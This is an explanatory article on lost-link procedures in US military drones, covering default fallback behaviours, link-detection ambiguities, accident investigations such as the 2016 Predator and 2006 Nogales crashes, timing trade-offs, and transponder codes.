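# Lost-link procedures in military drones and the incidents where they failed

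## What a lost link is and what a drone is set to do about it

A lost-link procedure is the set of instructions that a remotely flown aircraft follows when the radio connection to its crew fails. Nobody is on board to take over, so people must decide in advance what the aircraft will do until the connection returns. It might fly home, circle where it is, or carry on. A drone's default behaviour is what it does when no valid instruction reaches it. Its designers fix part of this beforehand, and its crew fills in the rest.

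Much of the public evidence on how these procedures work and fail comes from two American drones. The MQ-1 Predator is a one-ton propeller aircraft that can stay in the air for most of a day. The MQ-9 Reaper, which replaced it, has a 66-foot wingspan, flies about twice as fast and carries more weapons. General Atomics, a San Diego company, developed both. When the US Air Force loses one, it usually appoints an accident investigation board, a panel that questions the crew, studies the data logs and writes a public report.

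### Two crews and two links

A Reaper has a basic crew of two. The pilot flies the aircraft and commands the mission, and the sensor operator runs the cameras and weapons. They sit in a cockpit called a ground control station.

The U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9 Reaper Fact Sheet* (2020) describes the usual way of dividing a flight between more than one crew, called "remote split operations". A launch crew near the runway handles take-off and landing over a line-of-sight radio, which needs a clear path between the ground antenna and the aircraft. A mission crew, typically in the United States, flies the rest of the flight by satellite. This keeps most of the people at home and only a few at the forward base.

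The two ends can be far apart. In August 2025, a mission crew in South Dakota flew a Reaper for 19 hours in the US Central Command area, which includes the Middle East, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report, MQ-9A, T/N 13-004245*. The aircraft crashed on the way back to its base because of a chafed wire in the fuel control unit, not a problem with its link. Amentum, a contractor, supplies some of the launch crews at bases around the world.

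The split is becoming less strict. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Reaper* page reports that student Reaper crews now learn to take off and land by satellite, and the magazine's *Air Force conducts first of its kind combat refuel of CENTCOM drone* describes a Florida squadron using the technique during a refuelling stop in Southwest Asia. This requires fewer people and less equipment, but it may also make a failed satellite connection more dangerous, because a launch crew with its own radio is one of the few means of recovering the drone.

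The connection has two halves, whichever radio carries it. The command link, or uplink, takes the crew's instructions to the aircraft, and the return link, or downlink, brings back video and instrument readings. If only the command link fails, the crew can watch the aircraft but can't steer it. If only the return link fails, the aircraft still responds to the controls, but the crew can't see what it is doing.

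A lost link occurs when a data link fails and the crew can no longer control the drone, monitor it, or both. Some definitions are narrower. *UAS Contingency Management* (Fern, Rorie and Shively), a NASA-linked simulation study of how air traffic controllers cope with drone emergencies, defines it as losing positive control of the aircraft. That excludes a crew that still has control but has lost its view, and at least one such crew has flown a Predator into the ground without knowing it.

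### An ordinary lost link, from dropout to recovery

Most lost links end before anyone needs a procedure. The Washington Post's *War zones* reported in 2014 that outages usually last a few seconds and do no harm, based on a year-long review of more than 50,000 pages of accident reports and other records. A drone can lose its satellite connection if it banks too sharply, descends too fast, or there is an electrical fault on the ground. Several pilots told investigators that they were used to losing the link. One, testifying about a Predator that crashed in Afghanistan in April 2009, said crews start to fear for the aircraft after three to five minutes.

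When the outage goes on for longer, two things happen at once, one in the air and one on the ground.

When a drone in flight detects that commands have stopped arriving, it starts its emergency mission. On a Predator or Reaper, this is a stored route with instructions attached. The mission pilot enters it and must keep updating it during the flight, because a route home that makes sense from one location may not make sense from where the drone is two hours later. Typically the drone first flies in circles to allow time for the link to return. If the link doesn't return, the drone heads for its launch base.

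The crew on the ground tells the agencies controlling the airspace that it has lost the aircraft's link, and opens a checklist. The first step is to disable the command link, which crews call muting, because a half-working link can be worse than none. If commands are still getting through, the drone will follow whatever the controls happen to be set to, and a crew without a return link can't check what that is. Muting forces the aircraft into its emergency mission, so the crew at least knows what the aircraft should be doing. The crew and technicians then look for the fault and try to restore the connection, while radar operators, and sometimes other aircraft, look for the drone along its stored route.

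If the link returns, the crew can take over again. On 21 July 2008 a ground control station lost power while crews inside were flying three Predators over Afghanistan, and every screen went black. When the power came back several minutes later, two of the Predators were circling as programmed and their pilots regained control, but the third had disappeared.

If the satellite link stays down, a crew can still regain control by line-of-sight radio. Fern and colleagues explain that this is the usual reason for sending a drone back to base, where a crew can take control directly once it is close enough. A U.S. Air Force report on a Reaper lost in December 2014 describes a crew making this handover deliberately. The aircraft had briefly lost its return link, and when the picture came back, the pilot saw that the starter-generator had failed. The mission crew programmed a route to an emergency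 launch crew and then switched off the satellite link. The launch crew established its own uplink and gained control, but by then the battery was too weak for a safe landing, and supervisors told the crew to crash the aircraft into the mountains.

A permanent loss of link is hard to recognise at first because it begins the same way as a dropout. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report, MQ-1B, T/N 05-03143* covers a Predator that was about 16 hours into a mission on 4 September 2017, flying normally at 13,000 feet. A fresh crew took over and lost both links within a minute. The crew worked through the checklist. Radar controllers and a nearby fighter searched around the last known position and along the emergency route, but made no certain detection. Analysts later examined the cockpit's data logs and found no definite reason for the failure. The Predator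 was never found, and the investigating officer could conclude only that the link had failed and stayed down "for unknown reasons". An earlier U.S. Air Force report describes a similar loss in July 2011, when a Predator vanished over Afghanistan nearly 19 hours into a planned 22-hour flight.

### The four default behaviours

Designers have a fairly short menu to choose from.

- A drone can return, flying back to its base or to some other point where a crew can reach it by radio.
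- It can loiter, circling in one place in the hope that the link comes back.
- It can continue, following the route already in its memory as though nothing had happened.
- Or it can end the flight, by stopping its engine or crashing in a chosen place, which engineers call flight termination.

Real procedures often combine these. The Predator, for example, circles first and goes home later. Procedures also differ in timing. Fern and colleagues simulated three lost-link procedures then in use, which they picked using a Reaper flight manual and interviews with drone pilots. One turned the aircraft back a minute after the link failed, another did so after eight minutes, and the third kept to the programmed course. So an air traffic controller who knows only that a drone has lost its link can't tell where it will go. The aircraft also doesn't always do what its own crew expects. The study's examples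 include the RQ-170, a stealth drone that Iran captured in 2011.

### Four parts that can fail

A lost-link procedure needs more than a sensible default behaviour. It has four parts that must work together, and each has failed at least once. A trigger must detect that the link has gone and start the emergency mission. The stored plan must suit the aircraft's current location, and the aircraft must be physically able to fly it. If these fail, people must be able to find the drone and recover it or, at worst, destroy it.

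The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report, MQ-1B, T/N 07-3198* (2017) reconstructs an accident on 8 March 2016 in which the trigger failed. A Predator pilot's console froze, and the crew lost both the command link and the return link. After they moved control to the second console, the picture returned for a few seconds and showed the aircraft heading south on its emergency mission. When the picture went again, the crew assumed that the drone was still on its way home. In fact the command link had come back without the return link, so the Predator dropped its emergency mission and turned northwest again, following the crew's last settings. The throttle on the second console was at idle, and the aircraft descended until it hit the ground. The emergency mission may have been sound, but it could run only while the command link was down, and the crew had no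 clear sign that the link was back.

Another Predator crashed two months earlier, in January 2016, probably in part because its stored emergency mission was faulty. The U.S. Air Force investigation found that failing computer memory had likely corrupted the mission. When the drone lost its command link, it started the mission and flew towards an unintended waypoint, losing height until it crashed.

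Sometimes the aircraft can't fly any plan at all. In November 2009, a short-circuited alternator cable cut electrical power to a Predator 20 minutes after it left Kandahar, in southern Afghanistan. Searchers gave up after two days, and troops came across the wreckage five weeks later, seven miles from the base. A drone without power is also harder to track because it can't run its transponder, the device that broadcasts its position, and most models carry no backup battery for it because of the weight. In other cases, the public account doesn't explain why the plan never ran. A Predator that lost its satellite link over southeastern Turkey in August 2017 did not attempt to fly its emergency mission, according to Air Force Times' *That second Predator crash in four days back in 2017* (2019).

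The unsuccessful search of September 2017 is one example of the backstop's limits. The backstop worked in September 2009, when US fighters shot down an armed Reaper that was flying uncontrolled towards Tajikistan.

### How often it happens

Link dropouts are so common that crews and investigators treat them as routine. The officer who investigated the March 2016 crash declined to count the loss of the return link as a significant contributing factor because it was "such a common occurrence". The available counts cover only crashes. They leave out a drone that loses its link, circles for four minutes and reconnects, so they can't show what share of lost links end well, and they make the procedures look worse than they are.

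The Washington Post still has the best historical figures for losses. It identified 418 major crashes of US military drones between September 2001 and the end of 2013. Of these, 194 were Class A accidents, which destroyed the aircraft or, by 2014 standards, did at least $2 million of damage. Links failed around the time of the crash in more than a quarter of the accidents the Post examined. That share presumably refers to the Class A accidents, because the military withheld even the dates and places of the others. If so, it comes to at least 49 aircraft.

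A lost link did not necessarily bring down all 49 drones. An electrical fault can disable both the link and the aircraft, and a drone that flies into a mountain also loses its link. Cases in which the link failed and the aircraft then vanished are much rarer. The Washington Post's *Over Afghanistan, drones that vanished without a trace* counts four, all Predators carrying Hellfire missiles.

Accident rates from all causes fell over the same period. The Predator had 13.7 Class A accidents per 100,000 flight hours in its first dozen years and 4.79 from 2009 to 2014. Over roughly the same five years, the Reaper's rate was 3.17, compared with 1.96 for the F-16 fighter.

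Newer counts contain less information about links. Drone Wars UK, a British group, keeps a list of large military drone crashes around the world since 2007, last updated in June 2024, which the group says is almost certainly incomplete. Most entries give only the phase of flight or note a shootdown, and very few mention a lost link. One of those few is the entry for a Heron 1 belonging to Frontex, the European Union's border agency, which came down off Crete in August 2023.

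The largest recent set of losses comes from the war between the United States and Iran that began in February 2026. US officials told The Washington Post that the US had lost at least 45 Reapers, about a quarter of its prewar fleet, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US lost 45 Reaper drones during Iran war, equaling 25% of stockpile*. Congressional Research Service figures from October also list 45 Reapers, among 81 US aircraft destroyed or damaged, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Military Records 81 Aircraft Lost or Damaged in Iran War* (2026). *US has lost or sustained damage to 81 aircraft* (Lendon, 2026) puts the total cost at between $1.9 billion and $3.3 billion.

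One official said that Iran had not shot down all of the Reapers, and that in a number of cases communication between drone and operator had failed. The official did not say how many, according to Responsible Statecraft's *The Iran war flushed $1.3 billion of Reaper drones down the drain*, and the Pentagon declined to comment. In July another defence official had put Iran's shootdowns at roughly 30. Subtracting that from 45 would not reliably give the number of lost links, because the lower figure is older and rounded, and drones also crash for other reasons.

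## How the aircraft and its crew detect that the link is gone

A Predator or Reaper starts its emergency mission when it stops receiving commands, whatever the reason. The equipment may have failed, the crew may have switched off their transmitter, or another crew may be transmitting on the same frequency. According to Air Combat Command's *MQ-9A Accident Investigation Report Released*, a Reaper landing in Kuwait in 2020 lost its uplink because of another crew's transmission. Losing only the return link, from the aircraft to the crew, does not start the emergency mission.

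Crews learn almost everything they know about the aircraft through the return link, including most signs that the command link has failed. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report, MQ-9A, T/N 14-4267* describes a Reaper losing its command link at Kanoya Air Base, Japan, in August 2023. The crew heard a loud beep, saw a red warning, and saw the picture switch from the daylight camera to infrared. They could see the picture change only because the return link was still working.

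When the return link from the aircraft fails, the crew's screens freeze. According to the U.S. Air Force report on a Predator that vanished over Afghanistan in July 2011, the crew saw the picture freeze and received warnings for "loss of data" and "loss of clock". From such warnings, a crew can tell that nothing is coming down from the aircraft, but not whether commands are still going up.

### Four combinations of links

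With two links that can each be up or down, there are four possible states.

| Command link | Return link | What the aircraft does | What the crew can tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | Follows the controls | The aircraft is responding |
| Down | Up | Flies its emergency mission | The command link has failed, and the crew can watch the emergency mission |
| Down | Down | Flies its emergency mission | The screens are frozen or blank |
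| Up | Down | Follows the controls | The screens are frozen or blank |

The situations in the last two rows look identical from the cockpit. A crew that guesses wrong may leave the controls alone because it believes they are disconnected.

A return link can also degrade without failing, which may be more dangerous than a blank screen because the crew still has something to steer by. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report, MQ-1B, T/N 04-3129* describes a Predator that crashed this way on 2 February 2016. The aircraft was returning early with a suspected engine fault, and a launch crew had taken over to land it. The pilot was descending with the landing gear down, in a landing mode that disables the autopilot's stall protection, when the picture began to break up.

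Twenty seconds later the pilot announced that the link was lost. The sensor operator found that he could still control the camera, so the command link was evidently working. The readings on the screens came and went. Following the checklist for this situation would have sent the aircraft into its emergency mission. The pilot chose not to because he worried that the weak engine couldn't carry the aircraft past a populated area on the way to its emergency orbit. He kept flying by readings that were wrong. With the aircraft close to a stall, he commanded a large roll and rudder movement to the left, and the Predator went into a spin.

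The crew only then switched off the transmitter, hoping the aircraft would recover by itself. It hit a cultivated field less than a minute later. The investigating officer gave the skipped checklist as the cause. He noted that the engine, though weak, had been able to hold the aircraft level at 10,000 feet, and he believed the emergency mission would have left enough time to restore the link.

### The Predator of 8 March 2016

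Unlike the February crew, which knew that its commands might be getting through, another Predator crew five weeks later was wrongly certain that its commands weren't. The previous section outlined this later accident, but the U.S. Air Force report has enough detail to reconstruct it much more closely. Times are in Greenwich Mean Time.

The crew, at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, waited out several hours of thunderstorms before taking control from the launch crew at about 14:15. The aircraft was climbing northwest with the autopilot's heading hold and airspeed hold engaged. The pilot had only 74 hours on the Predator. An instructor pilot with about 1,000 hours then made an unscheduled visit to the control station to observe. The pilot was anxious because he expected the instructor to test his knowledge. While discussing the correct climbing speed, the pilot and sensor operator forgot to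 update the emergency mission and flew past its waypoint.

At 14:54, the pilot tried to update the waypoint and his console froze because of a software fault that certain sequences of display selections could trigger. At the same moment, the sensor operator received warnings that the aircraft had lost its link.

Separate checklists covered a frozen console and a lost link, but neither covered both at once. The pilot and sensor operator wanted to deal with the console first, but the instructor directed them to the lost-link checklist, which begins with disabling the command link. They couldn't do that from a frozen console, so they went back to the console checklist.

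At 15:06, the crew transferred control to the sensor operator's console. The two consoles have the same levers, but on the sensor operator's side the throttle lever controls the camera's zoom. The lever was all the way back, which meant idle once the console became the pilot's. The checklist had no step for matching the levers before the transfer.

Both links then worked for five to seven seconds, and the display updated to show the Predator heading south on its emergency mission. The links then dropped again, and at about the same time the instructor took a phone call from the wing's operations centre. The satellite relay station had muted the satellite link, and the instructor asked for it back.

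That request removed the aircraft's protection, because the Predator had no commands to follow except its emergency mission while the signal was muted. When the station unmuted the signal, the command link came back but the return link did not, and nothing changed on the crew's screens. General Atomics thought the most likely reason was that the second console held the wrong encryption keys, although the investigating officer found no other evidence that the keys played a part.

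The Predator turned back to the northwest, as the heading hold required. The airspeed hold keeps a constant speed by raising or lowering the nose, and with the engine at idle it could maintain speed only by descending. The crew believed the aircraft was safe and returning to base, and kept looking for the fault.

At 15:14, the Predator dropped below radar coverage, still heading northwest. The crew believed it was flying south, but radar was by then the only evidence of its course.

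**15:21.** The aircraft hit the ground, at about this time.

The investigating officer found that the cause was a combination of the idle throttle, the airspeed hold, and the loss of the return link without any "reasonably discernable indication" that the command link was still transmitting.

One of two contributing factors he also named was the checklists, which he called "poorly written". They gave no guidance on handling the two emergencies together, and the console checklist did not tell the crew to match the throttles or make sure the aircraft was muted before the transfer. More experienced pilots had already worked out their own procedure for a frozen console. They muted the aircraft first, then either reset the console or moved to a spare control station. This went against the checklist, but the officer judged it "clearly a better procedure".

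The other was the instructor's unscheduled presence. The pilot thought the instructor was now responsible for the emergency, while the instructor thought he was only helping and the pilot was in full control. The officer believed better communication would have improved the chances of saving the aircraft. That is plausible, but the checklists look like the more serious problem, because a calm crew with a clear leader could have followed the console checklist exactly and still ended up with an idle throttle and an unmuted aircraft.

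### The Predator B lost near Nogales in 2006

A console transfer had brought down a drone of the same family ten years earlier, a Predator B, which the Air Force calls the Reaper. US Customs and Border Protection owned the aircraft and used it to patrol the Mexican border, and General Atomics supplied the pilots. It crashed in the desert near Nogales, Arizona, before dawn on 25 April 2006, within 100 yards of a house, but nobody was hurt.

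The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the flight from the control station's data logs in its *Brief of Accident* (2007). According to the brief, the pilot's console froze soon after he took over at 03:00, and he decided to move to the camera operator's console. On the pilot's console, one lever controls the fuel valve, which is open when the lever is forward and shut when it is in the middle. On the camera operator's console, the same lever adjusts the camera's iris, and operators normally leave it in the middle, which locks the setting. The pilot transferred control at 03:32:57 without moving the lever forward. Four seconds later, a warning appeared that the engine had stopped.

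Here the checklist included the step that was missing in 2016, matching the levers, but the pilot was in a hurry and didn't use the checklist. He had 519 hours on the smaller Predator, whose console has no such lever, and 27 on the Predator B.

The pilot noticed that the aircraft was losing height but couldn't tell why. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Safety Recommendation* (2007), a letter to Customs and Border Protection, explains how he could have missed a dead engine. The camera operator's main display doesn't normally show engine readings. A secondary display showed the warning, but among several others and in no order of urgency. The audible alarm was the same tone for every fault, and a technician who heard it thought it referred to the backup satellite link. The pilot wrongly concluded that the second console had frozen too. The investigators believed he should have been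 able to restart the engine if he had recognised the problem quickly. A Coast Guard crew had restarted the engine of a very similar drone in July 2004, after a console transfer cut off its fuel.

Instead, the technician switched off the ground transmitter to force the aircraft into its lost-link procedure, which had the same effect as muting. Telemetry and radar data showed that the Predator B then began to fly its stored route. The route called for a climb to 15,000 feet, but the aircraft was gliding with its fuel valve closed and wasn't programmed to reopen it. An instructor came in shortly after the transmitter went off and saw that the levers were in the wrong positions. By then the aircraft had sunk below the ground antenna's line of sight, so nobody could send it a command to correct the mistake.

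Without an engine, the drone couldn't reach the series of points on the way back to the airfield where its official flight authorisation called for 30-minute holds. An early press account by Graham Warwick in Flight International made the outcome look like a failure of the lost-link procedure. Warwick reported that the aircraft should have flown to a safe area, loitered for 30 minutes, and then landed in a chosen place if the link was still out. But the Safety Board found that the aircraft could not land without a link. If the link never came back, it would have followed its route until it ran out of fuel and crashed somewhere along the way. The board recommended adding a safe zone for a crash landing.

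The board blamed the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the absence of the instructor he was required to have with him when he flew. It also listed the repeated console freezes as a factor. The control station's log recorded nine in the three months before the crash, including two on the day of the flight. Staff usually restarted the system and carried on. Before this flight they had swapped the main processor boards between the two consoles, which may only have moved the fault from one to the other.

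### Why crews mute a transmitter that may be working

Switching off the transmitter in an emergency gives up whatever control the crew still has, but it prevents the link from coming back unexpectedly, which can be more dangerous than the link staying down. A control lever is always in some position, and an aircraft receiving a valid signal cannot distinguish a pilot's decision from a lever that somebody left at idle.

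In the accident at Kanoya, the Reaper's uplink failed just after touchdown, when the pilot had pulled the throttle back to idle. The aircraft automatically went to full power and took off again, as designed. Six seconds after lift-off, the uplink returned and control reverted to the pilot's levers, which were still at idle. The engine lost power, and the Reaper stalled and hit the runway, a loss of $21.5 million. Launch crews' standard precaution against this is to move the levers to match what the aircraft is doing or to switch off the transmitter.

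Air & Space Forces Magazine's *A Weak Link* describes a similar incident during a Predator take-off in April 2015. The pilot was holding right rudder to correct a drift when the signal dropped and the aircraft began to take off by itself. The sensor operator was slow to carry out the procedure that stops ground commands from interfering with the aircraft's automatic response. When the signal briefly returned, it carried the rudder command, and the Predator swerved towards the edge of the runway.

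Muting gives the crew time to set the controls properly before the aircraft responds to them again. It also determines which of the last two rows of the table applies.

Muting the uplink commits the aircraft to its stored plan, which may be out of date. In May 2017 a Reaper crew lost the return link and cut the uplink about a minute later, as the procedure required. The pilot had tried to send an updated emergency mission, but it never reached the aircraft, which flew away from the airfield, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force investigation finds Reaper crashed after signal lost* (2018). Muting also prevents the crew from fixing anything on board. At Nogales, moving a single lever might have saved the aircraft if the transmitter had been on.

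Muting the link works best when the aircraft is healthy, has plenty of height and has a current emergency mission. In February 2016 the pilot was reasonably worried about his engine, but the alternative to muting was to fly by instruments he couldn't trust. The case for muting was even stronger in March 2016, because the aircraft had nothing wrong with it and was already flying its emergency mission. The console had frozen, but the satellite station could still mute the link from outside the cockpit, and briefly did.

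### What an unambiguous trigger would need

A control station can show that its transmitter is on, but it needs information from the aircraft to show that the aircraft is receiving. When the return link is down, that information has to arrive by another path, so a better warning light would solve only part of the problem.

The crew might be able to learn the aircraft's state from its transponder. In the February 2016 incident, the approach controller saw an emergency code from the aircraft on radar after the crew switched off its transmitter. If a drone sent a distinctive code whenever, and only when, it was flying its emergency mission, a controller could see the code and tell the crew by telephone. This wouldn't always work. The March 2016 Predator descended out of radar coverage, and the Nogales aircraft shut down its transponder to save battery power after the engine stopped.

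Another approach would be to change the rule for handing control back. In the March 2016 and Kanoya accidents, the automatic behaviour started when the aircraft lost the signal and ended when it regained it. The aircraft could instead continue its emergency mission until the crew sent a deliberate command to resume control, and the control station could block that command until the return link was working and the levers matched the aircraft's actual settings. However, a crew with a lasting return-link failure could then never take over, even if flying without data from the aircraft was the best option left. That risk seems acceptable at high altitude, though perhaps not near the ground.

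After the Nogales crash, engineers proposed a more limited safeguard that would have blocked a transfer between consoles while their levers were in different positions. In October 2007, the Safety Board could not judge its effectiveness because Customs and Border Protection and General Atomics had not released the design details.

The U.S. Air Force's current rules rely more on the crew. *MQ-9—Operations Procedures*, which took effect in January 2023, requires Reaper crews to check the data link and the emergency mission at least once an hour. If more than one qualified pilot is present, they must decide who is in command before taking control of the aircraft. When something goes wrong, the pilot in command should admit only people with relevant expertise to the control station. During a go-around, when an aircraft abandons a landing and climbs away, the sensor operator must look at the pilot's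 throttle and confirm that it is set for a climb. At Kanoya, seven months after the manual took effect, the sensor operator missed this check, and the throttle was still at idle when the uplink came back.

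## The choice of behaviour: return, loiter, continue or end the flight

None of the four default behaviours is safe everywhere. The best choice depends mostly on what surrounds the drone when its link fails. Turning back immediately may be sensible near a hostile border but dangerous on an approach path full of airliners.

### Returning to base

A drone set to return needs enough fuel for the trip, a reliable fix on its position, and a route clear of mountains and other aircraft. It may also need somebody to land it, as the Predator B lost near Nogales did.

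Like a Predator or Reaper, the RQ-4 Global Hawk, a large jet-powered surveillance drone, returns to base automatically when it loses its link, according to *Technical problem for a USAF Global Hawk* (2022). ItaMilRadar, the Italian flight-tracking website that published the report, followed a Global Hawk that sent a lost-communications code over Greece at 02:12 one day in May 2022. The drone continued for about 40 minutes, then abandoned its mission and headed for its base in Sicily. It regained contact over the Ionian Sea at around 06:00 and was operating over the eastern Black Sea by 13:00.

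Returning probably gives the best chance of getting the aircraft back, and it takes secret equipment away from hostile territory. But the aircraft crosses everything between it and the base with nobody controlling it. Returning because of a temporary fault can also lose hours of surveillance, as it did in 2022.

### Loitering

A loitering drone needs enough fuel for the wait, a position fix accurate enough to keep its circle in place, and a block of airspace that no other aircraft is using. Predators loiter only as the first stage of their emergency mission.

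A loitering drone stays in one area, so searchers know where to look and the crew can resume the mission where it stopped. But circling doesn't bring the drone closer to a ground antenna, and if the cause of the failure is local, such as a jammer, the drone stays exposed to it. Over hostile territory, loitering also gives air defences more time to shoot.

Loitering may be the worst choice for air traffic controllers if the drone starts circling wherever it is when it loses its link. Fern and colleagues did not test this in their simulation, but they gave it as an example of a deliberately disruptive procedure when they listed the simulation's limits. Planners can avoid much of the disruption by choosing the loiter location beforehand and having the drone fly there first.

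### Continuing on course

A drone can continue only if somebody has programmed a complete route, with something sensible at the end of it.

Continuing the planned route is usually the easiest behaviour for controllers to handle, because they already know the route. However, the drone reverts to its stored plan, which may differ from what its pilot last agreed with a controller. In the version that Fern and colleagues simulated, the pilot had asked for a change of altitude before the link failed. Afterwards the drone kept its course but returned to its programmed 14,000 feet, a change of 1,000 feet.

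Continuing keeps the mission going through a short outage and postpones the harder problem of recovering the drone. The drone also keeps flying towards whatever lies ahead, which may be another country if its navigation is wrong too, as with the strike drones that have strayed into Estonia.

### Ending the flight

*Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Lost Link* (2016), a US Federal Aviation Administration notice to controllers, lists an unrecoverable lost link, a loss of control or another failure that makes flying unsafe as grounds for flight termination. Ending a flight needs little fuel and no landing crew, but it requires a place where the wreckage won't hurt anyone and a way to get the drone there.

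Ending the flight sacrifices the aircraft but gives the operator some control over where it comes down. US forces did this in March 2023, after a Russian fighter struck the propeller of a Reaper over the Black Sea. They brought the drone down in international waters, according to U.S. European Command's *US Air Force MQ-9 camera footage* (2023). People who knew the facts made the decision, and they made it because of the damage rather than a lost link.

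Automatic flight termination is harder to design because the drone needs a rule for when a link counts as unrecoverable. A rule that triggers too early destroys aircraft that would have reconnected a minute later.

### Combining them

The usual solution is a time limit, which works best as the last stage of a longer plan. The FAA notice calls for every lost-link procedure to include a route, orbit points, altitudes, communications procedures and preplanned termination points in case nobody can recover the drone. An aircraft with such a plan might fly to a quiet area, circle there for half an hour, and then come down in a chosen spot. If it can land by itself, it can end the flight that way instead of crashing.

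A combined plan is only as good as its last stage. It also contains more waypoints and timings for somebody to enter wrongly.

### How long to wait before turning back

Choosing a return also means choosing how long the drone continues on its course before turning back. A Predator flying away from home at 110 knots covers 14.7 nautical miles in eight minutes. Because it must then fly the same distance back, an eight-minute delay adds about 29 nautical miles and 16 minutes to the flight.

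Suppose the link fails with a border 10 nautical miles ahead. The table compares three delays, ignoring wind and the width of the turn. The last column covers a different case, where the link comes back after three minutes.

| Delay | Distance flown before turning | With a border 10 miles ahead | If the link returns after three minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1.8 miles | Turns 8.2 miles short of it | Has been flying back for two minutes |
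| 4 minutes | 7.3 miles | Turns 2.7 miles short of it | Still on course |
| 8 minutes | 14.7 miles | Crosses it and flies 4.7 miles beyond | Still on course |

Waiting helps when the dropout is short, as most are. A drone that turned back at every dropout would complete little of its mission. In the three-minute example, the drone with the one-minute delay reverses course twice and loses four minutes of its mission. A controller also has to keep other aircraft away from both turns.

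Waiting is harmful when the drone is flying towards a hazard. The longest safe delay is the distance to the hazard divided by the drone's speed, which here is about five and a half minutes. With the eight-minute delay, the drone spends about five minutes on the wrong side of the border. The same calculation applies to a busy block of airspace.

Speed makes a large difference. The Vietnamese news article *UAV hơn 200 triệu USD của NATO đứt kết nối* (VnExpress, 2026) gives the Global Hawk's top speed as 630 kilometres an hour, or about 340 knots. At that speed the drone would reach the border in under two minutes. The Global Hawk of May 2022 flew on for 40 minutes before turning back and could have covered up to about 420 kilometres in that time. The flight did no harm over Greece, but it could have been serious further east.

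### A simulation with twelve controllers

Around 2013, Fern and colleagues tested how much the choice of lost-link behaviour matters to air traffic controllers. They recruited twelve retired controllers who had an average of 25 years' experience in approach control and had all worked in the Southern California airspace that the simulation reproduced. The controllers had to guide a busy flow of aircraft, about half of them bound for Los Angeles, around a single drone based on the Predator and flying at 110 knots.

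Each controller worked through five conditions twice, in runs of 17 minutes:

- Nothing went wrong.
- The drone lost its link and turned back after one minute.
- The drone lost its link and turned back after eight minutes.
- The drone lost its link, kept to its course and returned to its programmed altitude.
- The drone lost oil pressure and immediately began an emergency landing at an air base near the centre of the sector, descending about 10,000 feet.

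The researchers expected sudden or large manoeuvres to make the controllers' job harder and the airspace less safe. They measured safety by counting how often two aircraft came within three nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. The average was 0.60 times per run. It was highest, at 0.83, when the drone turned back after one minute, and lowest, at 0.46, when it made an emergency landing, but these differences were not statistically significant.

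The measures of workload also varied little. The researchers timed how long controllers took to accept an aircraft from a neighbouring sector, on the assumption that busier controllers would take longer. The average ranged from 57.5 seconds when the drone continued its flight to 62.7 seconds when it made an emergency landing. The controllers' ratings of their own workload ranged from 3.64 to 4.02 on a seven-point scale and were highest in the runs where nothing went wrong. The time and distance that other aircraft flew through the sector hardly changed.

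The controllers ranked continuing best, followed by the eight-minute return, the one-minute return and the emergency landing, and gave the same order for safety, efficiency and workload. The researchers' hypothesis would predict this order, but the emergency landing, which the controllers ranked last, had produced the fewest losses of separation.

The null result does not prove that the behaviours are equally safe. Over 24 runs, averages of 0.83 and 0.46 come to about 20 and 11 losses of separation respectively. A real difference of that size would matter a great deal in everyday traffic, but with twelve people it is hard to tell from chance. The standard error for the one-minute return was 0.27, so its true average could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.4.

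The set-up also made differences hard to find. The experiment used one drone, one pattern of traffic and no scripted conflict between aircraft. With an eight-minute delay before the turn, at most nine minutes of the run remained in which it could cause trouble. The controllers were used to fitting slow police helicopters around airliners, and the FAA had already accepted most of the procedures because they caused little disruption. Every run included the drone, so its presence alone may have added work that hid any effect of its emergencies. Fern and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and advise caution. Their experiment also measured only the effect on one sector of civil traffic, so it couldn't show which behaviour is most likely to save the drone or keep it out of another country.

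A later FAA simulation found clearer signs that timing matters. In *Validation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems Contingency Procedures and Requirements*, Thompson, Sollenberger and colleagues (2020) studied controllers handling high-altitude traffic between airports. They varied how long the controllers waited to learn the route of a drone that had lost its link, and how long after that the drone made its first turn. When the drone turned after two minutes, many controllers had not yet entered its new route into their system. The controllers said they needed at least four minutes and preferred more.

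Thompson and colleagues recommended that controllers receive the route within two minutes of the lost-link signal, and that the aircraft not turn for at least four minutes after that. The two intervals can total six minutes, in which a Predator flies 11 nautical miles, far enough to cross the border in the example above.

The delay that suits controllers could be too long near a front line. A committee advising the FAA has recommended standard lost-link procedures, which would make drones easier to predict in civil airspace, but military crews would still need to set a shorter delay for some parts of a flight.

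### What the transponder codes mean

A controller often first learns of a lost link from a four-digit transponder code. Code 7700 means a general emergency and 7600 means radio failure. Code 7400, which the FAA introduced in October 2016, means that a drone has lost its control link. A distinctive signal like this could have helped the Predator crew of March 2016 if the aircraft had stayed on radar.

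Controllers respond differently to codes 7400 and 7600. FAA's *Section 2. Beacon/ADS-B Systems*, part of the current American controllers' manual, tells a controller who sees 7400 to look up the drone's lost-link procedure and coordinate with others so that the drone can follow it. For 7600, the controller follows the rules for radio failure. Flightradar24's *Squawk 7400* points out that a crewed aircraft with a failed radio still has a pilot who can see and steer, whereas a drone without a link has nobody in control.

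There is also a case for keeping 7400 separate from 7700. CANSO's *Proposal on Issuance of a Secondary Surveillance Radar SSR Special Purpose Code* (2020), from an association of air traffic control providers, argued that a drone with a failed link is normally still flying stably. A separate code for lost link leaves 7700 available to signal something worse, such as an engine failure.

A US Navy MQ-4C Triton, a maritime relative of the Global Hawk, seems to have sent the codes in this way over the Persian Gulf on 9 April 2026. It signalled 7400 and descended from 52,000 to 9,500 feet in just under 15 minutes. The code reportedly changed to 7700 before the aircraft vanished from flight-tracking sites, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Confirms MQ-4C Triton Crash* (2026). Outsiders still learned little about the cause, because 7700 by itself doesn't show the kind of emergency or how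 serious it is, as TWZ's *Navy MQ-4C Triton Surveillance Drone Crash In The Middle East Finally Confirmed* notes.

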